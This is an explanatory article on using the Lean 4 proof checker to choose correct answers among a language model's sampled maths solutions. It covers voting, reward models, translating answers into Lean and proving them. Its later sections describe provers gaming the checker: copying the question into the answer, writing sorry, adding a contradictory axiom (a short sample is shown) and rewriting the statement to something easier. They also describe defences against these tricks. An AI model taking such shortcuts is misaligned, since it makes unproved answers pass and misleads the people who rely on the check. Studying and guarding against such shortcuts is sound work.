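# Using the Lean 4 proof checker to select correct answers from language models' sampled maths solutions

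## Choosing among sampled answers, and what Lean can check

Answer selection means picking one of several answers a language model has given to the same question, without knowing which is right. In mathematics, systems usually count how often each answer appears or have a second model score the solutions. A newer approach uses Lean 4, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. The system turns each answer into a formal claim, has a model try to prove it, and prefers answers whose proofs pass the check. In *FANS*, Yao, Wang and Zhang (2025) presented one of the first such systems for ordinary maths questions.

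### Why sample more than once

A language model picks each word partly at random, so it can reach different answers to the same problem on different runs. On a hard problem, the solver (the model that writes the solutions) may reach the right answer only once in ten runs, or once in a hundred, so sampling many solutions gives it more chances. Choosing a correct solution is then trivial with an answer key, since it only requires keeping one that matches. Benchmarks come with answer keys, but someone with a real question doesn't have one, and the solver's wrong solutions are usually as fluent as its right ones.

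Take a small problem with a trap in it. A hiker walks up a path at 2 km/h and comes back down the same path at 3 km/h. What is the average speed over the whole walk? The tempting answer is 2.5, halfway between the two speeds. The right answer is 2.4, because the hiker spends more time on the slow leg. Suppose a solver writes eight solutions, and two different scoring models, A and B, each give every solution a score between 0 and 1. (The numbers are invented.)

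| Sample | Final answer as written | Value | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 5/2 | 2.5 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 12/5 | 2.4 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 7 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 5/2 | 2.5 | 0.62 | 0.52 |

A *candidate answer* is the final answer of one sampled solution. Candidates with the same value form an *answer class*, so 2.5 and 5/2 belong together, as do 2.4 and 12/5, and these eight samples contain three classes. Software sorts the candidates into classes, and it can fail on trivial differences in notation. *PRIME* (2026), a benchmark for answer checkers, includes a rule-based checker that fails to match "4pi" with "4π". Better tools, such as Math-Verify, test whether two expressions are mathematically equivalent. *Aligning Language Models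 with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses Math-Verify for grading.

### pass@n and the selection rate

The standard measure of what sampling achieves is pass@n, also called coverage: the share of problems for which at least one of n attempts is correct. Researchers usually estimate it by drawing a larger number of samples N for each problem, counting the c correct ones, and working out the chance that a random subset of n contains at least one of them:

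$$1 - \binom{N-c}{n} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}$$

They then average over problems. For the hiker problem, N is 8 and c is 2, so a randomly chosen sample is correct 25% of the time, and a random four of the eight include at least one correct answer 79% of the time.

A method that only chooses among candidates can't return an answer that isn't there. Its accuracy therefore splits into two factors:

accuracy = (share of problems with the right answer among the candidates) × (share of those problems on which the method chooses it)

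Pass@n is the share of problems for which at least one of n sampled answers is right. The selection rate is the share of those problems for which the selector picks a right answer, and the product of the two is the final accuracy. Feng and Shi (2026), in *Formalize Once, Edit the Rest*, report their Lean-based results in terms of these two rates, which is useful because a strong solver can otherwise make a poor selector look good.

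In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026), a model with one billion parameters answered 512 grade-school word problems 32 times each. A single sample was right 20.9% of the time. At least one of the 32 samples was right on 77.2% of the problems (pass@32), which is the score a perfect checker would have reached. Choosing the most common answer scored 45.5%, so the vote found the right answer on about 59% of the problems where at least one sample was right.

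More samples don't close this gap by themselves. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 solutions per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on 128 problems from the MATH benchmark. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, pass@n rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. They tried voting, a reward model, and a vote weighted by reward scores, and the method that improved most over the same range rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Its selection rate fell from about 49% to 42%, because the problems that gained a right answer from the extra samples were mostly ones where right answers were rare, and these are the hardest to select correctly.

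These rare right answers usually come from sound reasoning that a better checker could detect, rather than from lucky guesses. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions with correct final answers to grade-school problems and found sound reasoning in over 90% of them. Of 15 solutions to problems that the solver got right at most a tenth of the time, 11 were sound.

But the checker has to be very good. Hou also took the perfect checker and flipped some of its verdicts at random. With 10% flipped, accuracy dropped from 77.2% to 53.1%, and with 30% flipped it was 28.7%. A formula from Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, helps explain why a 10% error rate costs so much. Let p be the chance that a sample is right, τ the chance that the checker passes a right answer, and f the chance that it passes a wrong one. If the system returns a random answer from those that passed, then with more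 and more samples its accuracy on that problem approaches

$$\frac{\tau p}{\tau p + f(1-p)}$$

and stays there. Put in τ = 0.9 and f = 0.1. On a problem like the hiker's, where a quarter of the samples are right, the limit is 75%. Where only one sample in twenty is right, it is 32%. Passing a few wrong answers does little harm on easy problems and a lot of harm on problems where the right answer is rare, which is where a checker would be most useful.

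### Majority voting

Majority voting goes back to Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, and many papers still call it self-consistency. The procedure is short:

1. Sample n solutions with some randomness.
2. Read off the final answer of each and ignore the reasoning.
3. Group the answers into classes.
4. Return the largest class.

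Majority voting needs no training and no second model. With 40 samples per question, it raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a large Google model from 2022, from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

The vote relies on Wang and colleagues' hypothesis that correct lines of reasoning, however different, tend to reach the same answer, while mistakes lead to different answers. In the hiker problem, most of the mistakes lead to the same answer. Averaging the two speeds is an easy error, and five of the eight samples make it, so the vote selects 2.5, with two votes for a second answer and one for a third.

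Drawing more samples doesn't help with a problem like this. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) showed that the accuracy of voting converges to a limit that depends only on the model's distribution of answers. If the solver's most likely answer is the incorrect 2.5, a large enough vote returns 2.5 every time, whereas a single random sample would be right 25% of the time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models on 198 hard multiple-choice science questions and found that voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other.

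Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared Qwen3 models with and without the reasoning mode that makes them reason at length before answering, sampling eight answers per problem. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to coincide in all ten comparisons across five benchmarks, which is bad for voting. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, the chance rose from 0.38 to 0.51. Reasoning also produced fewer wrong answers, and the share of problems on which under half of the samples were right fell from 37% to 14%. Althoubi finds that the two effects on voting roughly cancel.

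When most samples were right, voting returned a wrong answer at most 0.2% of the time. When under half were right, it returned the right answer on only about 10% of problems for the reasoning models and 14% for the others, though the data can't establish whether that difference is real. Some of those problems had no right sample, so no way of choosing among the samples could have solved them, but another signal could help on the rest. On this evidence, weighting the votes by the model's own confidence doesn't seem to help. Althoubi tried 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark, and none beat the plain vote by a statistically significant margin.

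### Outcome reward models

An outcome reward model (ORM) is a trained model that reads a whole solution and scores how likely its final answer is to be correct. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, set out the recipe, in the paper that also introduced GSM8K:

1. Train a solver briefly on problems with worked solutions.
2. Have it write 100 solutions to each training problem, and label each one correct if its final answer matches the key.
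3. Train a second model to predict that label from the problem and the solution.
4. On a new problem, sample 100 solutions, score them all, and return the one with the highest score.

Step 4 uses *best-of-n*, which means sampling n solutions and returning the one that scores highest on some signal. The appeal is that the answer key is needed only during training.

A reward model can overrule a majority. In the table, model A gives its top score to sample 3 and returns 12/5, which is right. Model B gives its top score to sample 2 and returns 5/2, which is wrong. On average, B still scores the two right solutions higher (0.83) than the five that end in 2.5 (about 0.61). But best-of-n uses only the top-scoring solution, so it returns a wrong answer if even one wrong solution scores higher than all the right ones.

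Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, turn this into a theory. Suppose the scores of right and wrong solutions to a problem follow two bell curves, with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$. If right solutions score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, then best-of-n improves at first and later gets worse, because a bigger sample makes an extreme wrong score more likely. The best wrong score catches up with the best right one at roughly

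$$n = e^{r^2/2}, \quad \text{where } r = \frac{\mu_c - \mu_w}{\sigma_w - \sigma_c}$$

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.3, that is about 260 samples. Cobbe and colleagues had already seen a similar decline. Results with their smaller reward model improved up to 400 solutions per problem and got worse beyond that, which they attributed to wrong solutions that happened to score highly.

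Another weakness is that the training labels depend only on the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning is labelled as good, and the reward model learns from it. Reward models may also transfer badly to solvers unlike those that produced their training data. Yao and colleagues had three reward models choose among solutions to MATH-500 written by Mistral-7B. Mistral's own reward model reached 42.4% and DeepSeek's 38.8%, and the paper concludes that reward models may not generalise to other models' output. However, a reward model from the Qwen family reached 45.8%, which complicates that conclusion. Size and quality of training seem to matter at least as much as family.

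*GenSelect* (2025) explains that process reward models grade the steps of a solution as well as its outcome. Consulting more models does not guarantee that wrong answers will be caught. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500 were judged correct by at least six of eight language-model judges.

### What Lean checks

A vote measures agreement among the sampled answers, and a reward model gives a learned estimate of their quality. Even a high count or score doesn't guarantee that an answer is correct. In 2024, Brown and colleagues suggested translating the informal problem into a language like Lean so that a proof checker can check the answers.

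Leonardo de Moura started the Lean project at Microsoft Research in 2013, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Introduction*, and Lean 4.0 came out in September 2023. Here is the hiker problem in Lean, with the candidate 12/5 filled in:

```lean
theorem hiker (d : ℝ) (hd : 0 < d) :
    2 * d / (d / 2 + d / 3) = 12 / 5 := by
  rw [div_eq_iff (by positivity)]
  ring
```

Everything before the `:=` is the *statement* that, for any positive real number d (the length of the path), the total distance 2d divided by the total time d/2 + d/3 equals 12/5. The last two lines are the *proof*. Each is a *tactic*, a command that transforms whatever remains to be shown. The first confirms that the total time isn't zero and then multiplies out the division, and the second finishes the algebra. When nothing remains to be shown, Lean reports that no goals are left.

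*From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) explains that Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type, much as 0.7 is an object of the type "real number". To check a proof, a small program called the *kernel* mechanically checks that the object has the stated type.

We can let a language model write the proofs because the kernel checks them. However complicated or unreliable a tactic or model is, its output must end as a proof in the kernel's own language, and the kernel rejects invalid proofs. *Type Checking in Lean 4* points out that even an arbitrarily complex proof-finding program therefore adds nothing to what one has to trust. Checkers written independently by other people also give some protection against bugs in the kernel itself. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"* lists several that accept all of Lean's main mathematical library, the fastest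 in about a minute.

That library is Mathlib, which volunteers maintain separately from Lean. Lean itself includes little mathematics. It defines the natural numbers, but *Capturing properties of planar diagrams in Lean proof assistant software* (2025) notes that prime numbers are defined in Mathlib. As of September 2026, Mathlib held more than 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions, by the count in *When Does Structured Knowledge Help Neural Theorem Proving?* (2026). In answer selection, a translator needs Mathlib's definitions to express a problem, and a proof can cite its theorems.

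If we change 12/5 in the statement to 5/2, the statement becomes false, but Lean still accepts it as well formed because it compares two real numbers. A statement that Lean accepts as well formed is *type-checked*. If the candidate had been the pair (2, 3), type-checking would have failed, because a number can't equal a pair. Type-checking can therefore rule out some wrong answers, but it can't tell whether 12/5 or 5/2 is correct.

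Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, `sorry`, makes this easy to get wrong in practice. A statement followed by `sorry` produces a warning but no error, and translation models commonly write their output this way. A program that checks only whether the file compiles will therefore pass the false 5/2 version. For their main results, Feng and Shi select answers by type-checking alone, and they say plainly that this certifies that a statement is well formed, not that the answer is true.

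A `sorry` can also be in an earlier result that the proof uses. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends printing every axiom that a theorem depends on. Three standard axioms are harmless, but `sorryAx` means that the proof or a result it uses is unfinished. The same page treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious and advises stricter checks for them than the tick marks in an editor. That advice applies to a selection pipeline, because nobody reviews the proofs.

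*End-to-End Formalization of Quantum Error Correction* (2026) notes that even a complete proof requires trusting that the kernel is correct and that the Lean statement means the same thing as the informal claim. For maths questions, the second is the bigger concern, because a mistranslated problem can have a valid proof that doesn't show whether the candidate answer is correct.

### From samples to a choice in four steps

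1. **Extract the answer.** The solver writes n solutions. A program reads off the candidates and sorts them into answer classes. The hiker's eight samples leave three values to test: 2.5, 2.4 and 2.
2. **Translate.** An *autoformalizer*, a model trained for this job, turns the problem together with one candidate into a Lean statement which claims that the candidate is the answer. Lean type-checks it.
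3. **Prove.** A *prover*, usually another language model, tries to write a proof. If Lean checks a complete one, the candidate is *accepted*. Otherwise it is *unresolved*, which may mean that it is false, that the translation was bad, or only that the prover wasn't good enough.
4. **Select.** The simplest rule is *Lean-first selection*: return an accepted answer if there is one, and otherwise fall back on the vote or the reward model.

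If the translations are faithful, only 2.4 among the hiker's three values has a proof. If the prover finds that proof, the system selects 2.4, even though 2.5 leads it five to two in the vote. If the prover fails, all three candidates stay unresolved, and a system that falls back on the vote returns 2.5.

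## Writing a candidate answer as a Lean statement

The autoformalizer receives a question and one candidate answer, and must write a theorem that is true if the answer is right and false if it is wrong. Most questions with a definite answer can be stated this way, but the form of the theorem depends on the type of question. A small mistake in the theorem can make a right answer unprovable or a wrong one provable.

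### One question, two candidates

One of the examples from Yao and colleagues concerns two integers C and D that satisfy

$$\frac{4x-23}{x^2+5x-24} = \frac{C}{x-3} + \frac{D}{x+8}$$

whenever x is a real number other than −8 and 3. The question is what CD equals, and the candidate is −5. Slightly rearranged and split into lines, their translator's output is:

```lean
theorem product_CD
    (C D : ℤ)
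    (h : ∀ x : ℝ, x ≠ 3 ∧ x ≠ -8 →
      (4 * x - 23) / (x ^ 2 + 5 * x - 24)
        = C / (x - 3) + D / (x + 8)) :
    C * D = -5 := by
```

The first line names the theorem, and the second introduces C and D as arbitrary integers. The next three lines are a hypothesis, labelled `h`, that the equation holds for every real x other than 3 and −8. (Lean converts C and D to real numbers automatically because the formula divides them by real numbers.) The last line is the conclusion that any C and D satisfying `h` have a product of −5.

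Suppose another solution contains a sign error and ends in 5. If the translator treats the problem the same way, only the last line changes:

```lean
    C * D = 5 := by
```

Multiplying out the equation gives C + D = 4 and 8C − 3D = −23, so the only integers that satisfy `h` are C = −1 and D = 5. The first theorem is therefore true, although a prover may fail to find a proof of it. The same values are a counterexample to the second theorem, so it has no valid proof.

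All of this depends on the hypothesis being right. In Lean, dividing by zero gives 0. If the translator had not excluded x = 3 and x = −8, the equation would have to hold at those points too, which would force D = 0 (at x = 3) and C = 0 (at x = −8). But the equation fails at almost every other x when C and D are both 0, so no integers would satisfy `h`. A theorem whose hypothesis can't be satisfied is true whatever it concludes, so a prover could prove 5 as well as −5.

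### Different questions need different forms

The simplest questions ask for the value of an expression, and the Lean statement sets that expression equal to the candidate answer. For example, the translator wrote out the product log₂3 · log₃4 · … · log₇8 in full and set it equal to the candidate, 3, with no hypothesis.

"Find all" questions need more care. Feng and Shi include the problem of finding all real x with (x − 3)³ + (x − 7)³ = (2x − 10)³, which has the solutions 3, 5 and 7. With an explicit type for x, the statement is an equality between two sets:

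```lean
theorem solutions :
    {x : ℝ | (x - 3)^3 + (x - 7)^3 = (2 * x - 10)^3} = {3, 5, 7}
```

An equivalence, with ↔ for "if and only if", has the same meaning:

```lean
theorem solutions' (x : ℝ) :
    (x - 3)^3 + (x - 7)^3 = (2 * x - 10)^3 ↔ x = 3 ∨ x = 5 ∨ x = 7
```

Either form claims both that every listed number is a solution and that there are no others. If the translator writes only one of these claims, a wrong answer can pass the check. For an equation whose solutions are 3, 5 and 7, the statement "if x is 3 or 7, the equation holds" is true even though it omits 5, and so is "if the equation holds, x is 3, 5, 7 or 9", even though 9 isn't a solution.

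A maximum has two parts as well. Take the largest possible value of ab when a² + b² = 2, which is 1. It is true that ab ≤ 1 for all such a and b, but it is also true that ab ≤ 2, so a bound alone would let the wrong answer 2 through. The theorem also has to claim that some a and b reach the value. Mathlib's `IsGreatest` combines the two:

```lean
theorem max_product :
    IsGreatest {m : ℝ | ∃ a b : ℝ, a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 = 2 ∧ a * b = m} 1
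```

`IsLeast` does the same for a minimum. Yao and colleagues include an example in their translator's prompt, using `IsLeast` to state that 18 is the smallest positive integer t for which lcm(12, t)³ = (12t)². They still list mishandled maximum and minimum problems among the translation errors that often lead to wrong selections.

When the answer is a tuple, the translator can write a separate equation for each component. One of Feng and Shi's problems asks for the coefficients (p, q, r) that make one polynomial divide another, and the conclusion is `p = 6 ∧ q = 31 ∧ r = -1`, where ∧ means "and". *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of a different approach, in which the problem is to convert the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates and the candidate is (3, π/2). The statement sets r to 3 and θ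 to π/2, then claims that r is positive, that θ is at least 0 and less than 2π, and that (r cos θ, r sin θ) equals (0, 3). Proving it shows that the candidate meets the conditions, but not that it is the only pair that does. That is enough here because the allowed ranges leave just one pair for this point. In a "find all" problem, the same approach would accept a single solution as the whole answer, even if there were others.

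In Mathlib, the interval [0, 2), closed on the left and open on the right, is `Set.Ico 0 2`, and [0, 2] is `Set.Icc 0 2`.

In a word problem, the translator also has to decide what the story means. In another of Yao and colleagues' examples, Sam carries a leaking bucket with 2 gallons of milk for 3 miles, and each mile leaves two thirds of the milk that was there when the mile began. The candidate is 16/27. Slightly shortened, the statement is:

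```lean
theorem bucket (milk : ℝ) (miles : ℕ) (kept : ℝ)
    (h₀ : milk = 2) (h₁ : miles = 3) (h₂ : kept = 2 / 3) :
    milk * kept ^ miles = 16 / 27 := by
```

The Lean statement reduces the story to its variable names and the equation 2 · (2/3)³ = 16/27. Lean can check the arithmetic, but it can't check whether multiplying by 2/3 for each mile matches the story. A translator that misread the leak as two thirds of a gallon per mile would write 2 − 3 · (2/3), and Lean would accept a proof that the answer is 0.

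Sometimes the translator does much of the solving. One problem is to find the volume of the smallest cube from which someone could cut a sphere of radius 3. The Lean statement defines the side of the cube as twice the radius, which is the geometrical step, leaving only 6³ = 216 to prove.

### False if the answer is wrong

*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents a selection system named CovCal. Its translation prompt includes the rule that "the theorem must be false if the answer is wrong", and forbids trivial identities in which the answer equals itself. The statement `(-5 : ℤ) = -5` contains the candidate and is easy to prove, but `(5 : ℤ) = 5` is also easy to prove, and neither involves C or D. One way to test a statement is to swap in a wrong answer and see whether the theorem becomes false. The bound without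 attainment fails this test, and so do the one-way versions of "find all". A prompt can't enforce the rule, though, and an audit of CovCal's proofs found many statements that break it.

The prompt's second rule requires rational or real numbers (ℚ or ℝ) wherever there is a division or a fraction, with an explicit type if necessary, as in `(125 : ℚ) / 9`. The rule is needed because every number in Lean has a type, and the same symbol can stand for different operations in different types. In the natural numbers, ℕ, division rounds down and subtraction stops at zero, so 12/5 is 2 and 2 − 3 is 0. Lean also treats a number as natural if nothing in the context settles its type.

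The hiker problem shows what can go wrong. The length of the path cancels out, so a translator might pick a convenient 6 km:

```lean
theorem hiker_6km : 2 * 6 / (6 / 2 + 6 / 3) = 5 / 2
```

The statement doesn't specify a type for any number, so Lean treats them all as natural numbers and rounds division down. The left side, 12/5, and the right side, 5/2, both become 2, so the theorem is true. It would also be true with 12/5 or 2 on the right, so all three of the hiker's candidates would be provable. Writing `(2 * 6 : ℚ)` at the start fixes this, because Lean then treats the other numbers as rational too.

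A missing type can also make the right answer unprovable. Without `: ℝ` in the set version of the cubic equation above, x would range over the natural numbers, where subtraction stops at zero. The solution set would become {0, 1, 2, 3, 7}, so the statement giving the right answer, {3, 5, 7}, would be false.

Lin and colleagues found errors of this kind in statements that translation models had written. One problem describes a strictly increasing sequence a₁, a₂, a₃, … in which a(2k−1), a(2k) and a(2k+1) form a geometric progression for every positive integer k. The Lean version let k be any natural number, including 0. For k = 0, the index 2k − 1 is 0 instead of −1, so the condition becomes a(0)² = a(0) · a(1), which forces a(0) = a(1). No strictly increasing sequence can satisfy this, so Lean accepted proofs for both 1 and 504 as the value of a₁. Another problem defines a function f with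 f(2) = −1 and asks for f(2023), which is 96. The Lean version gave f natural-number values, so no such function existed, and Lean accepted both 0 and 1 as the answer.

Counting conventions can cause similar trouble. One problem was to find the units digit of the sum of the first nine squares. Yao and colleagues' translator correctly summed over `Finset.range 10`, which contains the numbers from 0 to 9. With `Finset.range 9`, the sum would stop at 8², and the wrong answer 4 would be provable instead of 5.

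### Why not leave the answer blank

Some systems give the prover a theorem with a blank where the answer belongs, and let it fill in the blank and prove the result. This needs no candidates, but it has a loophole, which Lin and colleagues illustrate with the question of which real x satisfy x² = 4. The prover has to complete this:

```lean
{x : ℝ | x ^ 2 = 4} = _____
```

A model asked to solve x² = 4 over the real numbers can fill the answer blank with `{x : ℝ | x ^ 2 = 4}`, which only restates the question. The two sides of the Lean equation are then identical, so the proof takes a single step. Lean accepts the proof because it checks only validity, not whether the answer lists the solutions, 2 and −2.

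The loophole also affects training, because a prover rewarded for every accepted proof can earn rewards by copying the question as its answer. Blocking that requires a reference answer. When a solver supplies the candidates, the statement contains a definite answer such as {−2, 2} before the prover starts, and the prover can't replace it with something vaguer.

Lin and colleagues' own prover, Gobble-Prover, works with a blank for the answer, but it also receives a list of candidates. It may propose a value outside the list only if all the candidates are integers or finite decimals, because a plain number can't restate the problem's condition. In one test, Lin and colleagues gave it no candidates, and a manual review found that it did not copy the condition into the blank.

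### Training and prompting translators

Yao and colleagues trained their translator on 162,181 pairs of informal and formal statements. Most of them, 140,214, came from Lean Workbook, a collection of contest problems. *FormaRL* (2025) reports that Lean Workbook's creators collected the problems from the Art of Problem Solving website and translated them with a model they had trained. The new translator therefore learned mainly from another translator's output. (*FormaRL* counts only 25,200 pairs after filtering, so Yao and colleagues probably used a larger release.) Yao and colleagues produced the other 21,967 pairs in reverse, by having a general language model, Qwen-2.5-72B, write informal versions of existing Lean statements.

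The researchers wanted the translator to reason at length before writing Lean, but they had no examples of such reasoning about translation. They started from LoT-Solver, a model that already reasoned at length before writing Lean proofs. During training, they told it to translate without reasoning and left the reasoning part of each example empty. When they used the model, they told it to reason first, assuming its earlier training would carry over to translation.

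To test this, they measured the accuracy of the whole selection system on MATH-500, with Mistral-7B as the solver:

| Translator | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, with a few examples in the prompt | 33.8% |
| Fine-tuned, without long reasoning | 35.4% |
| Fine-tuned, with long reasoning | 37.4% |

The paper concludes that long reasoning gives more faithful translations, but the evidence is weak. The two-point gap on MATH-500 is only ten problems, and in the paper's main results the full system scores 36.4% with the same solver, which would halve the gap. The test also measures how often the system chooses the right answer, which it can do despite a bad translation.

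The training data consists largely of propositions to prove, but benchmark problems are questions, so the system adds "Show that it is" and the candidate answer to the end of each question. Yao and colleagues also tried having a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, first rewrite each question as a proper "prove that" problem. Accuracy was 35.4% with or without this step, and they dropped it.

Researchers in 2026 could also download specialised translators. Feng and Shi used Kimina-Autoformalizer-7B, and Lin and colleagues tested it alongside StepFun-Formalizer-7B and Goedel-Formalizer-V2-32B. These models need little prompting. The recommended prompt for Kimina-Autoformalizer, reprinted in *MathForm* (2026), contains a statement that the model is an expert in mathematics and Lean 4, the problem, and a name for the theorem. For general-purpose models, *MathForm* adds an instruction to leave out the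 proof and end with `sorry`, to keep them on task.

CovCal's main version uses a general coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and compensates for its lack of specialised training with retries. The model writes four Lean versions for each of the four most common answer classes. If Lean rejects a version, the model gets one chance to repair it, using the code and the error message. The repair prompt tells the model to preserve the intended meaning, because it could easily remove an error by deleting the part of the problem that caused it.

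Lin and colleagues used a frontier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as the translator in their answer-selection experiments, but they describe the open models as the practical choice for large-scale translation.

### How often the statements type-check

Feng and Shi ran Kimina-Autoformalizer once on each of eight candidates per problem, with Gemini 3 Pro as the solver. The table gives the share of statements that type-checked, for all candidates and for the right answer alone.

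| Benchmark | All candidates | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 87.5% | 87.3% |
| OlympiadBench | 76.8% | 77.6% |
| AMC 2022–2023 | 76.6% | 82.9% |
| AIME 2024 | 76.1% | 66.7% |

On the two large benchmarks, right answers type-checked about as often as candidates in general, as one would expect if most wrong answers are of the same type as the right one. Type-checking alone therefore does little to separate them. The gaps are larger on AMC and AIME, but these have only 83 and 30 problems here, so the gaps mean little. Some failures have nothing to do with the answer. Feng and Shi print three statements that Lean rejected, and in each of them the translator left out the theorem's name, which Lean requires. With eight candidates per problem, however, at least one statement type-checked on all but 18 of the 1,179 problems.

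CovCal's coding model did much worse, producing well-formed statements for only 411 (29%) of 1,403 answer classes from MATH-500 problems, despite the retries. Bourigault and colleagues then replaced it with Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, a model trained to write Lean proofs, and the share rose to 50%. The 32-billion-parameter version reached 49%, so training on Lean seems to have mattered more than size.

Common answers fared better than rare ones. Weighting each class by its number of samples raises the coding model's share from 29% to about 63%. This weighted share was 80% on the easiest problems and 52% on the hardest. It varied even more by subject, at 66% in algebra, 49% in geometry, and 28% in calculus and analysis.

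## Trying to prove the statement: what acceptance and failure show

Once a statement type-checks, a prover tries to write a proof. If Lean accepts the proof, the formal statement is true. Failed attempts are only weak evidence that the statement is false, because provers also fail on true statements.

### A proof in seven lines

In the CD problem from the previous section, the hypothesis `h` is that

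$$\frac{4x-23}{x^2+5x-24} = \frac{C}{x-3} + \frac{D}{x+8}$$

for every real x except 3 and −8, and the conclusion is that CD = −5. Yao and colleagues print the proof that their prover found:

```lean
  have h₁ := h 0 (by norm_num)
  have h₂ := h 1 (by norm_num)
  have h₃ := h (-1) (by norm_num)
  field_simp at h₁ h₂ h₃
  ring_nf at h₁ h₂ h₃
  norm_cast at h₁ h₂ h₃
  nlinarith
```

The first three lines substitute 0, 1 and −1 for x in the equation. Because `h` holds only when x is neither 3 nor −8, each line also needs a small proof that its value is allowed. The tactic `norm_num`, which proves facts about specific numbers, provides that proof.

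The next three lines tidy up. `field_simp` clears the fractions, `ring_nf` puts the algebra into a standard form, and `norm_cast` turns equations between real numbers back into equations between integers. Apart from the order of the terms, this is the result:

| x | Equation from `h` | After clearing fractions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23/24 = −C/3 + D/8 | 23 = −8C + 3D |
| 1 | 19/18 = −C/2 + D/9 | 19 = −9C + 2D |
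| −1 | 27/28 = −C/4 + D/7 | 27 = −7C + 4D |

A person would solve two of these equations, get C = −1 and D = 5, and multiply. `nlinarith` searches for a combination of the known equations, including products of pairs of them, that implies CD = −5. The third equation is redundant, since adding it to the second gives twice the first, but an unnecessary step doesn't invalidate a Lean proof.

Suppose the candidate had been 5. The first six lines would run as before, because they don't involve the answer. Only `nlinarith` would fail. But it can also fail on a true goal, if the combination it needs is more complicated than the ones it tries. The error message doesn't show which of these happened.

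### Fixed tactics and trained provers

CovCal, the selection system from Bourigault and colleagues, runs a fixed list of eight tactics and some short combinations of them on every statement, rather than using a model to write proofs. Each script has a limit of 20 seconds. The list includes `norm_num`, `nlinarith`, `omega` for linear arithmetic on integers, `simp` for simplifying with library facts, and `decide` for claims that a finite computation can settle.

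Trying a fixed list of tactics works when the translator has already reduced the problem to a calculation. For a MATH-500 problem about finding the 2003rd odd number, the translator wrote 2 · 2003 − 1 = 4005, and `norm_num` proved it. The leaking-bucket statement is nearly as easy, and Yao and colleagues' prover needed two tactics for it. A fixed list would probably fail on the CD statement, because no tactic on the list picks values of x to put into the hypothesis.

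A trained prover is a language model and can make such choices. Lin and colleagues describe the usual training, in which the model first learns from proofs that Lean has accepted. This often happens in rounds, where the model attempts new theorems and trains on the proofs that succeed. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model whenever Lean accepts a proof, so nobody has to grade the attempts by hand.

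Three well-known open models of this kind are DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Kimina-Prover and Goedel-Prover-V2. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 learned to break a theorem into smaller claims, Kimina-Prover reasons at length before it writes the proof, and Goedel-Prover-V2 learned to correct its proofs after Lean rejects them. (Goedel-Prover-V2 also appears in CovCal's experiments, but only as a translator. The fixed tactics still did the proving.)

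Some provers write one tactic at a time instead of a whole proof. After each tactic, Lean returns what remains to be shown, and a search program decides which partial proof to extend. The search discards invalid steps immediately, but it needs many calls to Lean. *FormalMATH* (Yu, Peng et al., 2025) compared the two approaches on 5,560 formal statements, from school olympiad problems to undergraduate theorems. Kimina-Prover, which writes whole proofs, proved 16.5% with 32 attempts per statement. The best tactic-by-tactic prover, BFS-Prover, proved 11.1% with a much larger search budget.

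They also found that giving a prover a human-written solution in ordinary language lowered its success rate. This matters for answer selection because every candidate comes with a written solution that the prover could use as a plan. The finding may not hold for newer provers, since at least one 2026 system passes the solution to its prover and proves far more than the 2025 models did.

### Checks against shortcuts

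A prover that earns a reward for every accepted proof can learn any trick that gets a file past the check. The crudest is to leave a gap with `sorry` or its relative `admit`. Lin and colleagues search every proof for such words before running Lean. A word search needs a complete list, however. Here is a "proof" that the hiker's two leading answers are equal:

```lean
axiom cheat : False

theorem equal_answers : (12 : ℚ) / 5 = 5 / 2 := cheat.elim
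```

The first line adds a contradiction as an axiom, and anything follows from a contradiction. Lean compiles this without an error. If we print the theorem's axioms, `cheat` appears in the list, so inspecting axioms is a better test than searching for forbidden words.

A prover can also change the statement and prove something easier. Lin and colleagues saw this when they gave Kimina-Prover-Distill-1.7B, a small version of Kimina-Prover, statements with an open slot for the answer. The model often rewrote other parts of the statement, and it produced valid proofs for only 8.1% of the statements. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), MathArena, a platform for testing models on mathematics, restores the original statement before checking the proof. Its instructions also forbid using `notation` or `alias` to get around this.

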